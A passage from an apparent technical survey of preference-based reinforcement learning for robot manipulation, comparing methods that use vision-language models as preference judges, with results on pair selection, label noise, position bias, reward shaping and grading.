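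| Steps apart | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 15 | 9 |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 25 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 32 | 1 |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 51 | fewer than 1 |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 71 | fewer than 1 |

The last two rows leave out the football task, and the last row also leaves out door closing, so part of the fall in abstentions in those rows may come from the change of tasks. Door closing had the highest abstention rates, at 89% for the closest frames, compared with 61% for the drawer task.

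Between the first row and the third, abstentions fell by less than nine percentage points, but the share of wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 2.9%. At these distances, choosing more distinct images helps mainly by making the labels more accurate. SPEAR's predictor can't learn directly which pairs the judge will label correctly, because it trains only on whether the judge answered. It improves accuracy only to the extent that the pairs the judge tends to answer are also the ones it gets right.

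The test also overstates how well the judges would label frames from an untrained policy. In a successful demonstration, a later frame usually shows more progress than an earlier one, but two frames from an untrained policy may look very different and still show equally little progress.

### Which part of the score matters

To compare selection rules, Wu and colleagues trained policies to open a drawer with each one. These are the average success rates:

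| Selection rule | Halfway through training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Uncertainty only | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Answerability only | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 58.4% | 80.7% |

Predicting whether the judge would answer accounted for most of the final improvement. Adding uncertainty mainly made learning faster. The last two rows differ by 11 points at the end of training, which is well within the variation between runs. The 36-point difference halfway through is harder to attribute to chance.

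These runs used a simulated judge because querying a real vision-language model for so many runs would have taken too long. The simulated judge abstained and made mistakes at rates fitted to the tests on the five models. It used the difference in the simulator's true reward in place of visual difference, so it mostly answered pairs with a clear difference in reward, which are also good pairs for training. A real judge could answer confidently about an irrelevant visual difference, or abstain on an important one because the arm blocked the view. So the ablation probably overstates how well answerability works by itself.

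The paper also calls the uncertainty-only rule both "entropy-only" and standard information gain, which are different scores. A pair on which every reward model predicts 50% gets the highest possible entropy score but an information gain of 0. It is unclear which of the two scores was used for the rule that reached only 21.0%.

### Where the saving came from

Wu and colleagues also compared SPEAR with RL-VLM-F's random selection using InternVL3 as a real judge. They counted the queries each method needed to reach 30% success on the drawer task:

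| | Random selection | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 911 | 284 |
| Usable labels | 729 | 676 |
| Time for queries and training the predictor | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

SPEAR needed 680 fewer queries, mostly because it had 627 fewer abstentions. The number of usable labels fell by only 7%, so there is little sign that each usable label improved the reward model more.

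Choosing pairs with a trained predictor also produced the labels sooner than choosing them at random. Both methods sent 40 pairs to the judge every 10,000 steps, so 960 queries correspond to about 240,000 steps of practice and 1,640 to about 410,000. Random selection might have closed much of this gap by sending more than 40 pairs each time, but the experiment kept the number fixed. Extra queries take a lot of time with a slow local model. With a hosted model at 0.02 cents per label, the price Ni and colleagues reported for RL-VLM-F, 680 extra queries would cost about 14 cents. Labeling more random pairs would then be simpler than training a predictor, but it wouldn't reduce wrong labels on close pairs.

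The comparison covers one task and one level of success, and the paper gives no spread between runs for it.

### Getting useful behaviour into the pool

Selection can't find a good pair if the policy hasn't produced one. SPEAR deals with this by starting the policy on a temporary reward.

A vision-language model writes the temporary reward as code, given the task description and a list of quantities the program can measure. Wu and colleagues allowed only quantities that could realistically be measured outside a simulator, such as distances between objects, and excluded goal coordinates supplied by the simulator. For the drawer, such a function might reward the gripper for approaching the handle. Its purpose is to produce attempts worth comparing, so it doesn't have to define success. While the policy trains on this temporary reward, the judge labels pairs and the reward model learns from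 the labels. The policy switches to the learned reward when its return on the temporary reward stops rising.

After the switch, SPEAR sometimes uses a random policy for part of an episode so that the agent doesn't settle into one narrow way of moving. It does this less often as training continues.

In another ablation with the simulated judge, the success rate on the drawer task was about 25% with neither addition, 67% with only the temporary reward, 74% with only the random interruptions and 88% with both. The interruptions alone took longer to help than the temporary reward alone, but did at least as well by the end. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from more varied behaviour rather than from the task knowledge in the code.

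Wu and colleagues also used the whole system for their real-robot runs, with the small Qwen3-VL model as the judge:

| Task | Steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 18,200 | 720 |
| Open a window | 16,600 | 660 |
| Push a ball | 12,600 | 500 |

On the physical robot, the judge received 20 pairs every 500 steps, ten times the rate used in the simulator. The arm learned all three tasks without demonstrations or a policy trained in simulation, which is good evidence that a small local model can supply labels quickly enough for a physical robot. The result is weak evidence for the selection rule, because the paper reports when each policy converged but gives no success rates, and the robot never trained on randomly chosen pairs for comparison.

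### Imagined trajectories that count as better

In Tu and colleagues' RL-SaLLM-F, the language model writes the better segment of a pair. After the model chooses between two real segments, a second prompt is used to generate a new one that starts from the same state as the winner and achieves the goal better. The new segment lists ten sets of coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target. The prompt specifies smooth movement in which the gripper reaches the object before the object moves.

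If the new segment has the right length and format, the program adds it to the training data and labels it as preferred over the real one, without a judge comparing the two.

The imagined movement doesn't have to be physically possible. In a drawer task, the model might write that the gripper reaches the handle in three steps when the real arm needs 30. Tu and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the policy never copies the movement and the reward model scores each state separately, so a gripper on the handle of a half-open drawer is a good state regardless of how it got there.

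This defence is reasonable when the arm could reach each state by some route. It is weaker when the states are impossible, as when a drawer slides open while the gripper is on the other side of the table. The reward model might then learn to ignore the gripper's position.

Without the imagined segments, success rates were poor on the four tasks that Tu and colleagues used for ablations. With them, the language model's accuracy on real pairs in the button task rose from 64.8% to 72.3%. The prompts hadn't changed, so accuracy probably rose because a better policy produced pairs that were easier to judge. On stored data from three tasks, reward models trained with imagined segments ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.9% without them. The total cost of a training run rose from $1.63 to $2.19.

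The labels can be wrong because the program assumes that the imagined segment is always better. Early in training, almost any sensible plan is better than an arm moving aimlessly. Once the policy is competent, a rough list of coordinates may well be worse than what the robot did, but the program will still label the list as better. Asking the model about each pair in both orders can't catch these errors, because the program never sends these pairs to a judge.

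When Tu and colleagues trained only on imagined pairs, performance often rose quickly and then became unstable, which fits this explanation. The imagined segments scored higher on average, under the simulator's true reward, than the segments the model had preferred. But many individual imagined segments could still have been worse, and the pairs containing them would have been labeled wrongly.

Ruiqi Wang and colleagues attribute RL-SaLLM-F's slow start on ManiSkill tasks to the same assumption, where each state has many more numbers for the language model to get right. They didn't test this explanation separately, and longer lists of numbers make ordinary labelling harder, which could also explain the slow start.

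### Starting trajectories from a program

PRIMT, Ruiqi Wang and colleagues' system, also adds generated trajectories but lets the judges decide whether they are better. Before training, a language model divides the task into three to five phases, such as approaching the handle, gripping it and pulling, and writes Python code for each. Running the code with different starting positions and settings, such as the gripper's approach height, produces 200 trajectories.

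It is easier to keep a long movement consistent by writing code than by writing every coordinate directly. In the button task, some generated trajectories press the button and others miss it. Even a miss is useful when paired with random movement, because the judge can recognise it as a plausible attempt. PRIMT chooses pairs by uncertainty, and its reward models' predictions often differ on these mixed pairs, so it tends to select them for labelling.

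The judges can identify a bad generated trajectory, so a mistake in the code doesn't automatically produce a wrong label. This requires an extra comparison for each pair, which has the usual chance of being wrong.

PRIMT's judges abstained less often with the starting trajectories than without them. In the ablations on opening a door and picking up an object, removing these trajectories slowed early learning, but final performance was similar. The trajectories seem to replace some early exploration without changing what the policy can eventually learn.

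### Changing one moment in a good trajectory

PRIMT generates other trajectories to deal with credit assignment. Once its judges clearly prefer one trajectory, a language model looks for the steps that made it better and changes them slightly to make the trajectory worse. In the examples, the robot hesitates before grasping a cube or holds it too long before letting go. The rest of the trajectory stays the same, apart from some smoothing of the neighbouring steps.

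The program rejects changes that are too large. It then has the language model compare the edited trajectory with the original, and keeps the pair only if the model prefers the original. Each preferred trajectory can have up to five edited versions.

Because almost everything else is the same, the difference in quality must come from the edit. PRIMT adds an auxiliary loss to the usual cross-entropy to make use of this:

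$$\text{auxiliary loss} = \sum_{\text{edited steps}} \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(s'_t) - r(s_t)}\right) + \sum_{\text{other steps}} \left(r(s_t) - r(s'_t)\right)^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the original state at step $t$ and $s'_t$ is the edited version's state. The first sum pushes the original's reward above the edited version's at each step the language model changed. If the original's reward at such a step is 0.6 and the edited version's is 0.5, the step adds 0.64 to the loss. If the gap widens to 2, it adds 0.13. The second sum penalises any difference in reward at the other steps.

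When an edit changes exactly one step, this extra loss only gives the pair more weight. The reward model gives identical states identical rewards, so the second sum is zero. The two total rewards then differ only at the edited step, so the first sum equals the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When smoothing has changed several steps, the extra loss instead assigns the difference in reward to the edited steps and keeps their neighbours' rewards equal across the pair.

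It made a large difference in practice. Ruiqi Wang and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the simulator's true rewards using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the average:

| Task | Full PRIMT | Edited trajectories, no auxiliary loss | No edited trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
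| Stack a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

In two tasks, picking up an object and opening a door, adding edited trajectories without the auxiliary loss gave a worse match than using no edited trajectories. Policies also did much worse without the loss on these tasks, the only ones on which the paper tested this. The size of the effect suggests that many edits changed more than one step, or that the extra weight mattered.

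Checking each edit is safer than assuming which trajectory is better, but the check isn't independent, because GPT-4o both makes the edit and judges it. If GPT-4o wrongly rates a brief pause before grasping as a serious fault, it will write trajectories with pauses and label them worse, and the reward model will learn to penalise pausing. A person could spot this kind of error by looking through a few dozen edits, because each pair differs in only one place.

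## Finding wrong labels and limiting their effect

PEBBLE's training loop does not detect wrong labels. The reward model fits whatever labels it receives, and the policy may then train for hours on the learned reward. Testing the judge on a few hundred pairs beforehand can show how often it is wrong and on which kinds of pair. The kinds of pair matter more than the error rate, because some remedies work only when the mistakes are random.

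### An audit before training

The pairs should resemble those the judge will see during training, so some should come from an untrained policy and some from a half-trained one. The audit has five steps:

1. A person labels about 200 pairs without seeing the model's answers, and may abstain. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, this takes 10 to 17 minutes.
2. The model judges every pair twice, with the segments in the opposite order the second time.
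3. The model judges each pair several more times in the same order, which shows how much its answers vary by chance.
4. For some sets of three segments, the model judges all three pairs. The person looks for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
5. The person sorts the pairs by difficulty and works out accuracy and abstention separately for each level.

A judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on how many of the pairs are close. A judge that is right on 98% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones scores 89% if a fifth of the pairs are close, and 64% if four fifths are. RL-VLM-F (Wang et al.) measured a pair's difficulty by the difference in true progress. Without a simulator, a person can mark each difference as obvious, slight or barely visible. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for 200 pairs and about 12 for a group of 40.

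The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle because it gives each segment one total reward. Its best fit to the three labels in a cycle makes the totals equal, as if all three pairs were ties. As a baseline, a judge that answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. Most of the evidence on cycles comes from models that grade chatbots' written answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that common ranking methods in that field assume, without testing it, that cycles don't occur. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 produces a significant number of cycles, and trying six different prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

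### Answers that depend on the order of the images

Müller and Kudenko ran the swap test on a large scale. For each of seven tasks, they took 100 images from expert runs and had a small vision-language model compare every image with every image, in both orders, which made 10,000 comparisons per task. They used Ovis2 for the Meta-World tasks and Qwen3-VL for three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with many distracting objects.

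| Task | Judge | Chose first image | Chose second image | Accuracy when it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 19% | 81% | 59.4% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 6% | 94% | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 6% | 93% | 47.7% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 11% | 89% | 48.5% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 54% | 40% | 75.3% |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 54% | 41% | 70.2% |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 37% | 56% | 60.4% |

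Every pair of images appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first and second equally often. Ovis2 mostly chose whichever image came second.

Discarding every pair on which the model changes its mind removes this bias, but the remaining labels aren't necessarily good. To pick the same window image both times, Ovis2 had to answer "first" once and "second" once. It answered "first" only 639 times, so at most 13% of the 4,950 distinct pairs could pass the check. When it chose the same position both times, exactly one of the two answers was right, so those pairs have an accuracy of 50%. The pairs that passed must account for the difference between 50% and the overall accuracy, which means that at least 90% of their labels were right. For the drawer, the same calculation shows that at most 11% of pairs passed and no more than about 40% of their labels were right. The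 swap test gives similar results for the two tasks, and only the comparison with known answers shows that the remaining labels are good for the window but worse than guessing for the drawer.

When Wu and colleagues tried RL-VLM-F's prompt for SPEAR, the models showed position bias, often favouring the later segment regardless of its content. They also attributed details of one image to the other. For example, if a drawer is closed in image 1 and open in image 2, a model might describe it as open in both. RL-VLM-F's second prompt contains only the written analysis, so the model cannot correct such an error by checking the images.

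SPEAR's prompt has the model analyse each segment alone, then compare the two analyses step by step, and encourages it to abstain when the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report that this prompt largely removed both problems, and that five models averaged 92.3% accuracy on the pairs they answered. They don't give a comparable figure for the original prompt, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the separate analyses and how much from the extra abstentions. SPEAR's queries took only slightly longer than RL-VLM-F's, averaging 31.4 seconds against 29.9.

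Larger models can have similar trouble. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested models on 300 questions about how a camera had moved between two images, then swapped the images, which should have reversed every answer. GPT-5, the most consistent model, reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Judging camera movement is a different task from judging progress, and newer models may do better, but the swap test is easy enough to run on any of them.

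Repeating a query with the options in the same order won't reveal position bias. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), the model LLaVA matched captions to images. It was right about 95% of the time when the correct image came first and 0.8% when it came second. These figures hardly changed when the model explained its answer at a different point in the reply, so its answers were very stable even though they reflected the position of the image.

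Even if some bias remains, a program can limit its effect by putting the segments in random order. A judge that always picks the second image then produces random labels. If the program always puts the newer segment second, the same judge's labels train the reward model to favour newer behaviour.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose the true reward gap between two kinds of segment is 2, so a judge following the Bradley-Terry model prefers the better kind with probability 0.88. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the probability becomes

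$$0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.73$$

A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of about 1 instead of 2, but it still gives the better segment the higher reward. With 40% flips, a label favors the better segment with probability 0.58, and the fitted gap is 0.3, which still ranks the segments correctly. For the preference to be two standard errors above an even split, the program needs about 15 labels on pairs of this kind at 20% flips and about 170 at 40%.

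Suppose the judge gets 70% of one kind of pair wrong, perhaps because the arm hides the handle in those images. It then picks the better segment with probability 0.3, so the fitted gap is −0.85 and the order is reversed. More labels only make this wrong estimate more precise. If a fifth of all pairs are of one kind, and the judge gets all of those wrong and the rest right, its overall accuracy is 80%, the same as with 20% random flips. But the reward model will learn the wrong order for that kind of pair.

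More labels can make up for random errors in training. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) flipped 30% of a scripted judge's labels and trained policies with a method designed for noisy labels. Doubling the number of labels raised success at pressing a button from 39% to 80%. A scoring model can also be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) had Mixtral compare states in a grid world, and 76% of its labels were right. The scoring model trained on them ranked 89% of pairs correctly, presumably because many of the errors cancelled out. In a harder grid with two locked doors, the gain was smaller, from 60% to 66%.

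*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared randomly flipped preference labels with flips concentrated on particular kinds of pair, at the same overall error rate. At an error rate of 10%, the concentrated errors did more damage in 83% of comparisons on three locomotion tasks. On a running task with 40% errors, policies averaged a return of 309 when the flips were random and 2 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model was least sure about.

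Concentrated errors can also do less harm than random ones if they fall on pairs where a mistake matters little. In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled CartPole images and got 45.8% of them wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. The policy still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate. With the 32-billion-parameter version, which got 7% wrong, the policy did worse than with random flips, reaching −158 compared with −22. This reversal is weak evidence because the larger models had only one run each, but accuracy alone doesn't predict how well a policy will train.

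### Voting, softer labels and robust losses

Voting means asking the judge about each pair several times and combining the answers, as PRIMT does. This strengthens whichever answer the judge tends to give. If each answer is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. But if the judge is wrong 70% of the time on some kind of pair, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time. The votes have to include both orders of each pair to counter position bias.

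Lin and colleagues keep all the answers instead of taking the majority. If three of five favour A, the label is in effect (0.6, 0.4), which fits a gap of 0.41. An even split fits a gap of zero. They first tested this with artificial labels in the grid with two locked doors, adding random errors independently to each simulated query. When labels were only 60% accurate, increasing the number of queries to ten raised the average return from zero to nearly the best possible. Independent errors are the ideal case for voting, so the test with Mixtral's real answers is more relevant. There, using five queries instead of one sped up learning and gave the highest returns in all four environments they tried.

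Label smoothing replaces each label of (1, 0) with something like (0.95, 0.05). This keeps the reward model's predicted probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1, but it softens right and wrong labels equally.

A robust loss instead reduces the influence of labels that differ strongly from the reward model's predictions. The simplest is the mean absolute error, the distance between the label and the predicted probability. At a predicted gap of 4, a reversed label produces a gradient on the gap of magnitude 0.98 under cross-entropy and only 0.02 under mean absolute error. However, a correct label has just as little influence when the reward model is confidently wrong. Truncated cross-entropy is a compromise between the two losses.

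Cheng and colleagues tested these methods with PEBBLE on labels from a scripted judge with 30% random flips. They also tried simply dropping the labels with the highest loss. The last row is their own method, RIME:

| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Press a button | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
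| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping high-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Smoothing made almost no difference. The robust losses helped on some tasks, and selecting labels helped most, although the results varied widely between runs. Dropping labels had an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice, because the program dropped up to 30% of them, which was exactly the error rate.

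RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction. If the prediction gives the labelled winner a reasonable probability, RIME keeps the label. If the probability is below 0.001, RIME treats the label as wrong and flips it. It leaves out labels that fall in between.

These results don't carry over well to other kinds of error. When Müller and Kudenko tried the mean absolute error on Ovis2's labels, it did no better than cross-entropy on any of four tasks. They suggest that Ovis2's bias toward the second image gives similar pairs opposite labels, which cross-entropy averages out. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three algorithms not designed to handle noise, on labels with concentrated errors. RIME came first in 6% of the cases on the running task and 37% to 44% on the other two.

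### Using the labels only as a guide

Müller and Kudenko's method, potential-based reward shaping, adds the progress bonus $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the environment's own success reward, where $\Phi$ is the state value learned from the labels. The bonuses can't change which policy is best because they cancel out over an episode. Each state's value enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

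$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero in the final state, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and one arm opens the drawer, passing through states with values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 before the episode ends. Its bonuses are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7, which add up to −0.1. A second arm hovers in a place that the judge overrates, passing through states with values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Its bonuses are 0.7, −0.6 and −0.2, which also add up to −0.1. The two arms therefore differ only in the environment's reward, which is higher for the arm that opened the drawer.

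The guarantee has four conditions:

- The environment must supply a reward for the real task. Without one, every policy from the same starting state has the same total.
- The bonus must use the same discount factor $\gamma$ as the return.
- $\Phi$ must depend on the state and not on the action. It may change during training, so the program can keep improving it with new labels.
- $\Phi$ must be zero in the last state of every episode. Otherwise, an agent could gain by finishing in a state that the judge overrates.

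Müller and Kudenko cap $\Phi$ at 0.9, which also ensures that a success reward of 1 is always larger than the value the agent loses when the episode ends.

In their experiments, shaping sped up learning on all five tasks where the judge did better than chance. On the button task, it beat a hand-written dense reward even though the labels were 59.4% accurate. Adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the success reward interfered with learning on three of those five tasks. On the drawer and door tasks, where Ovis2 did no better than chance, shaping still improved slightly on the success reward alone.

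They then replaced the model with a scripted judge of fixed accuracy and trained 20 policies at each accuracy level on the door task. Accuracy of 60% or more made learning faster. Below 50%, learning started more slowly than with no labels, but the policies still learned the task, even when every label was wrong. These policies eventually outperformed those trained on the success reward alone, perhaps because the misleading bonuses made them explore more.

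Lin and colleagues use a similar formula without a success reward:

$$r_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

A language model compares text descriptions of consecutive states, and a scoring model learns $\Phi$ from its answers. Using the change in $\Phi$ as the reward has three advantages. Any constant added to $\Phi$ cancels out, the agent gains nothing by waiting in a high-scoring state, and it earns a reward near zero for moving between two states on which the language model is evenly split. But the undiscounted total reward is the final state's score minus the first state's, so the labels still define the goal. Müller and Kudenko note that the method can therefore learn suboptimal policies.

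Lin and colleagues compared using differences in $\Phi$ as the reward with using $\Phi$ itself, in three grid worlds and three simple physics simulations. With GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which labelled 89% to 100% of grid pairs correctly, differences gave the fastest learning and the highest final returns in the grids. With one query per pair to Mixtral or the smaller Llama 3, both methods failed in the two grids with locked doors. In the physics simulations, differences made little improvement with the strong models, and using $\Phi$ itself sometimes did better with the weak ones. Taking differences therefore reduces the harm from uncertain labels but does not protect against labels that are consistently wrong.

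### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

An accurate judge is expensive, so it makes sense to use one only for the pairs that a cheap judge can't label reliably. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes PrefVLM, which does this with a person as the accurate judge. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, ROVED, which can use either a person or a large vision-language model.

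The cheap judge in both systems is LIV, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, much as CLIP does. The program adds up the scores over each 50-step segment, and the higher total wins. It then applies RIME's test, which for a clear preference label comes down to

$$D = -\log P(\text{labelled winner})$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction. If $D$ is below a lower threshold, the program keeps LIV's label. If $D$ is above 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.001, it flips the label. It treats pairs in between as doubtful and sends a random selection of them to the better judge, up to a fixed budget.

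The lower threshold moves during training:

$$\tau = -\log \rho + 0.5\,\rho + \beta\,s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that the program trusted in the last round, $s$ is the spread of $D$ across pairs, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5, the threshold starts at 3.2 and falls to 2.2. At first the program trusts any label that the reward model gives a probability of at least 4%, and later it requires at least 11%.

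The better judge's answers also train two small networks on top of LIV, so the cheap labels improve as well. These are the reported savings, relative to PEBBLE except in the last row:

| System and task | Expensive labels | Without the cheap judge | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefVLM, five Meta-World tasks | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| PrefVLM, starting from a related task | 500 | 2,000 | 75% |
| ROVED, most of eight Meta-World tasks | | | 50% |
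| ROVED, drawer opening | | | 80% |
| ROVED, starting from a related task (best case) | 2,500 | 25,000 | 90% |
| ROVED with Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with RL-VLM-F | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% |

A Gemini query took about five seconds, while LIV took less than 0.009 seconds per label. Sending the doubtful pairs to the better judge contributed to the saving. When the program sent random pairs instead, both systems did worse, though still better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels from that judge.

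The "human" in these experiments was almost certainly a scripted judge. Both papers refer to human feedback, but neither describes any annotators or instructions. Five runs of PEBBLE with 25,000 labels each would have taken a person more than 100 hours, and that is only one of many comparisons. The savings therefore rest on the assumption that the better judge is always right, even on pairs chosen because they were doubtful. Real people may be much less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues had five students with no robotics background label clips of a one-legged robot learning to backflip, nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert's reward function. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of those labels, while PEBBLE did much worse.

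The selection rule's more basic weakness is that it measures disagreement between the label and the reward model, not whether the label is right. Suppose LIV usually labels a gripper hovering in front of the handle as better than one pulling it. After enough of these labels, the reward model gives the hovering segment a 0.95 probability of being the better one. The next wrong label has a $D$ of 0.05, and the program accepts it. If LIV gets a later pair right, that label has a $D$ of 3.0 and may count as doubtful. Once the reward model's probability for the hovering segment is high enough, the program will flip the correct label.

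This is probably why PrefVLM's filter failed without human labels. Ghosh and colleagues found that it amplified the errors in LIV's labels. Li and colleagues tested this weakness directly by placing errors where they would agree with the reward model's predictions. With 40% of the labels wrong on the running task, the return was 26, compared with 309 when the errors were placed at random. On a walking task, however, these errors did less harm than random ones.

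The only way to find confident errors is to check some of the labels that the program has accepted. A person can use part of the labelling budget to check a random sample of them. If a sample of 60 contains no mistakes, the error rate among the accepted labels is probably below 5%. If several are wrong in the same way, the prompt, the camera view or the judge needs changing before training continues.

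## Alternatives to pairwise labels

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, and the judge must see two segments to make it. The label also leaves out how good either segment is. It is the same whether a shut drawer is compared with one open by a centimetre or with one fully open. If both drawers are shut, RL-VLM-F discards the pair.

A program can ask for a richer answer, such as a grade for one image or an order for several. These are the upper limits on what one answer can carry:

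| Answer | Images in the query | Possible answers | Most information | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two is better | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| One of three grades | 1 | 3 | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits |
| An order for four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 1.1 bits |

Real answers carry less information than the maximum, because some are wrong and some are easy to predict. If the drawer is shut in nearly every image and the judge grades 95% of images "bad", 4% "average" and 1% "good", each grade carries only about 0.3 bits on average.

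### Grading one segment at a time

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee et al., 2025) introduces ERL-VLM, which has a vision-language model rate segments one at a time. In Meta-World, each segment is a single image. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes the image in relation to the task, then uses that description to answer a second prompt with a rating of "bad", "average" or "good". The sample replies rate a closed drawer "bad", a slightly open one "average" and an open one "good".

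The reward model then has to learn from grades instead of comparisons. The program adds up the predicted rewards over each segment in a training batch and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It divides this range into one interval per grade, placing the boundaries so that each interval holds as many segments as the judge gave that grade. If the boundaries are $B_0 = 0$ up to $B_n = 1$, a segment with a rescaled total of $x$ has this probability of getting grade $i$:

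$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-(x - B_i)(x - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-(x - B_j)(x - B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when $x$ lies between the two boundaries, so the interval that contains $x$ gets the highest probability. With boundaries at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, a segment at 0.6 is most likely to be "average", but with a probability of only 35%, against 33% for "bad" and 32% for "good". These probabilities barely distinguish the grades, so the working code probably multiplies the exponent by a constant that the printed formula leaves out. Multiplying by 30, for example, would raise the 35% to 88%.

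Like a comparison, a grade doesn't fix the overall level of the reward, because the rescaling removes any change that raises every total by the same amount. But grades add a common scale, so two examples of a shut drawer from different stages of training end up in the same interval, even though the judge never compared them.

The method fails when every segment in a batch has the same grade. If all 512 segments are graded bad, the "bad" interval covers the whole range, and the reward model gets almost no information about which segments are better. Luu and colleagues found that training on ordinary random batches often produced a model that predicted the most common grade for every segment. Wang and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained RL-VLM-F's reward model on scores between 0 and 1. ERL-VLM therefore includes every grade in each batch and weights the loss according to how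 common each grade is.

It also replaces cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which for one segment comes to

$$\text{loss} = 2\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{the judge's grade})\bigr)$$

With the absolute error, a wrong grade can never add more than 2 to the loss. In tests that removed one part at a time, this change helped most. The balanced batches mattered mainly for Sweep Into and Drawer Open. Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing in place of the absolute error on the drawer task, but it didn't help.

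### Where grades have worked

Luu and colleagues tested ERL-VLM on three Meta-World tasks with 10,000 queries each. They also tested it on 20 tasks in ALFRED, a simulated household, with only 75 queries each (1,500 in total). The ALFRED agent follows written instructions, such as to pick up a mug or cool an egg in the fridge. To make exploration easier, the researchers gave the agent three human demonstrations of each task.

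ERL-VLM was tested on three Meta-World tasks and four types of ALFRED task. It did better than RL-VLM-F and two image-text similarity rewards on six of these seven, and about as well as RL-VLM-F on the drawer task. RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing in ALFRED. On picking up and placing objects, ERL-VLM also did better than the environment's own reward for success, presumably because its grades gave credit for partial progress as well.

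The ALFRED comparison is less even than the equal budgets suggest. The grading prompt asks for a separate grade for every step of a segment, and one sample reply contains 12 grades. A comparison query shows the model twice as many images but gets only one answer. If the budget counts queries, ERL-VLM trained on far more labels. Getting more labels per query is an advantage of grading, but a comparison prompt could also ask for scores on individual steps.

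On a real robot arm, the group collected 50 human-controlled demonstrations of each of three tasks, then had Gemini grade the images. Policies trained on the grades opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for policies trained with a reward only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for plain imitation. The latter two failed to place the gripper properly on the handle. Grades of real camera images therefore seem good enough to train on, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are better than pairwise labels, because no robot in it was trained on those.

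Luu and colleagues also tried the mean absolute error, a robust loss, in RL-VLM-F, but it helped only slightly. They take this as a sign that RL-VLM-F suffers more from ambiguous pairs than from noisy labels. Consistent labeling errors could also explain the result, because a robust loss can't correct them.

A later test was much less favourable to grades. Ni and colleagues reran both methods with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, using about 4,900 grades for ERL-VLM and 5,000 comparisons for RL-VLM-F. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

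| Task | ERL-VLM (grades) | RL-VLM-F (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 81% | 80% |
| Sweep Into | 24% | 58% |
| Drawer Open | 100% | 100% |
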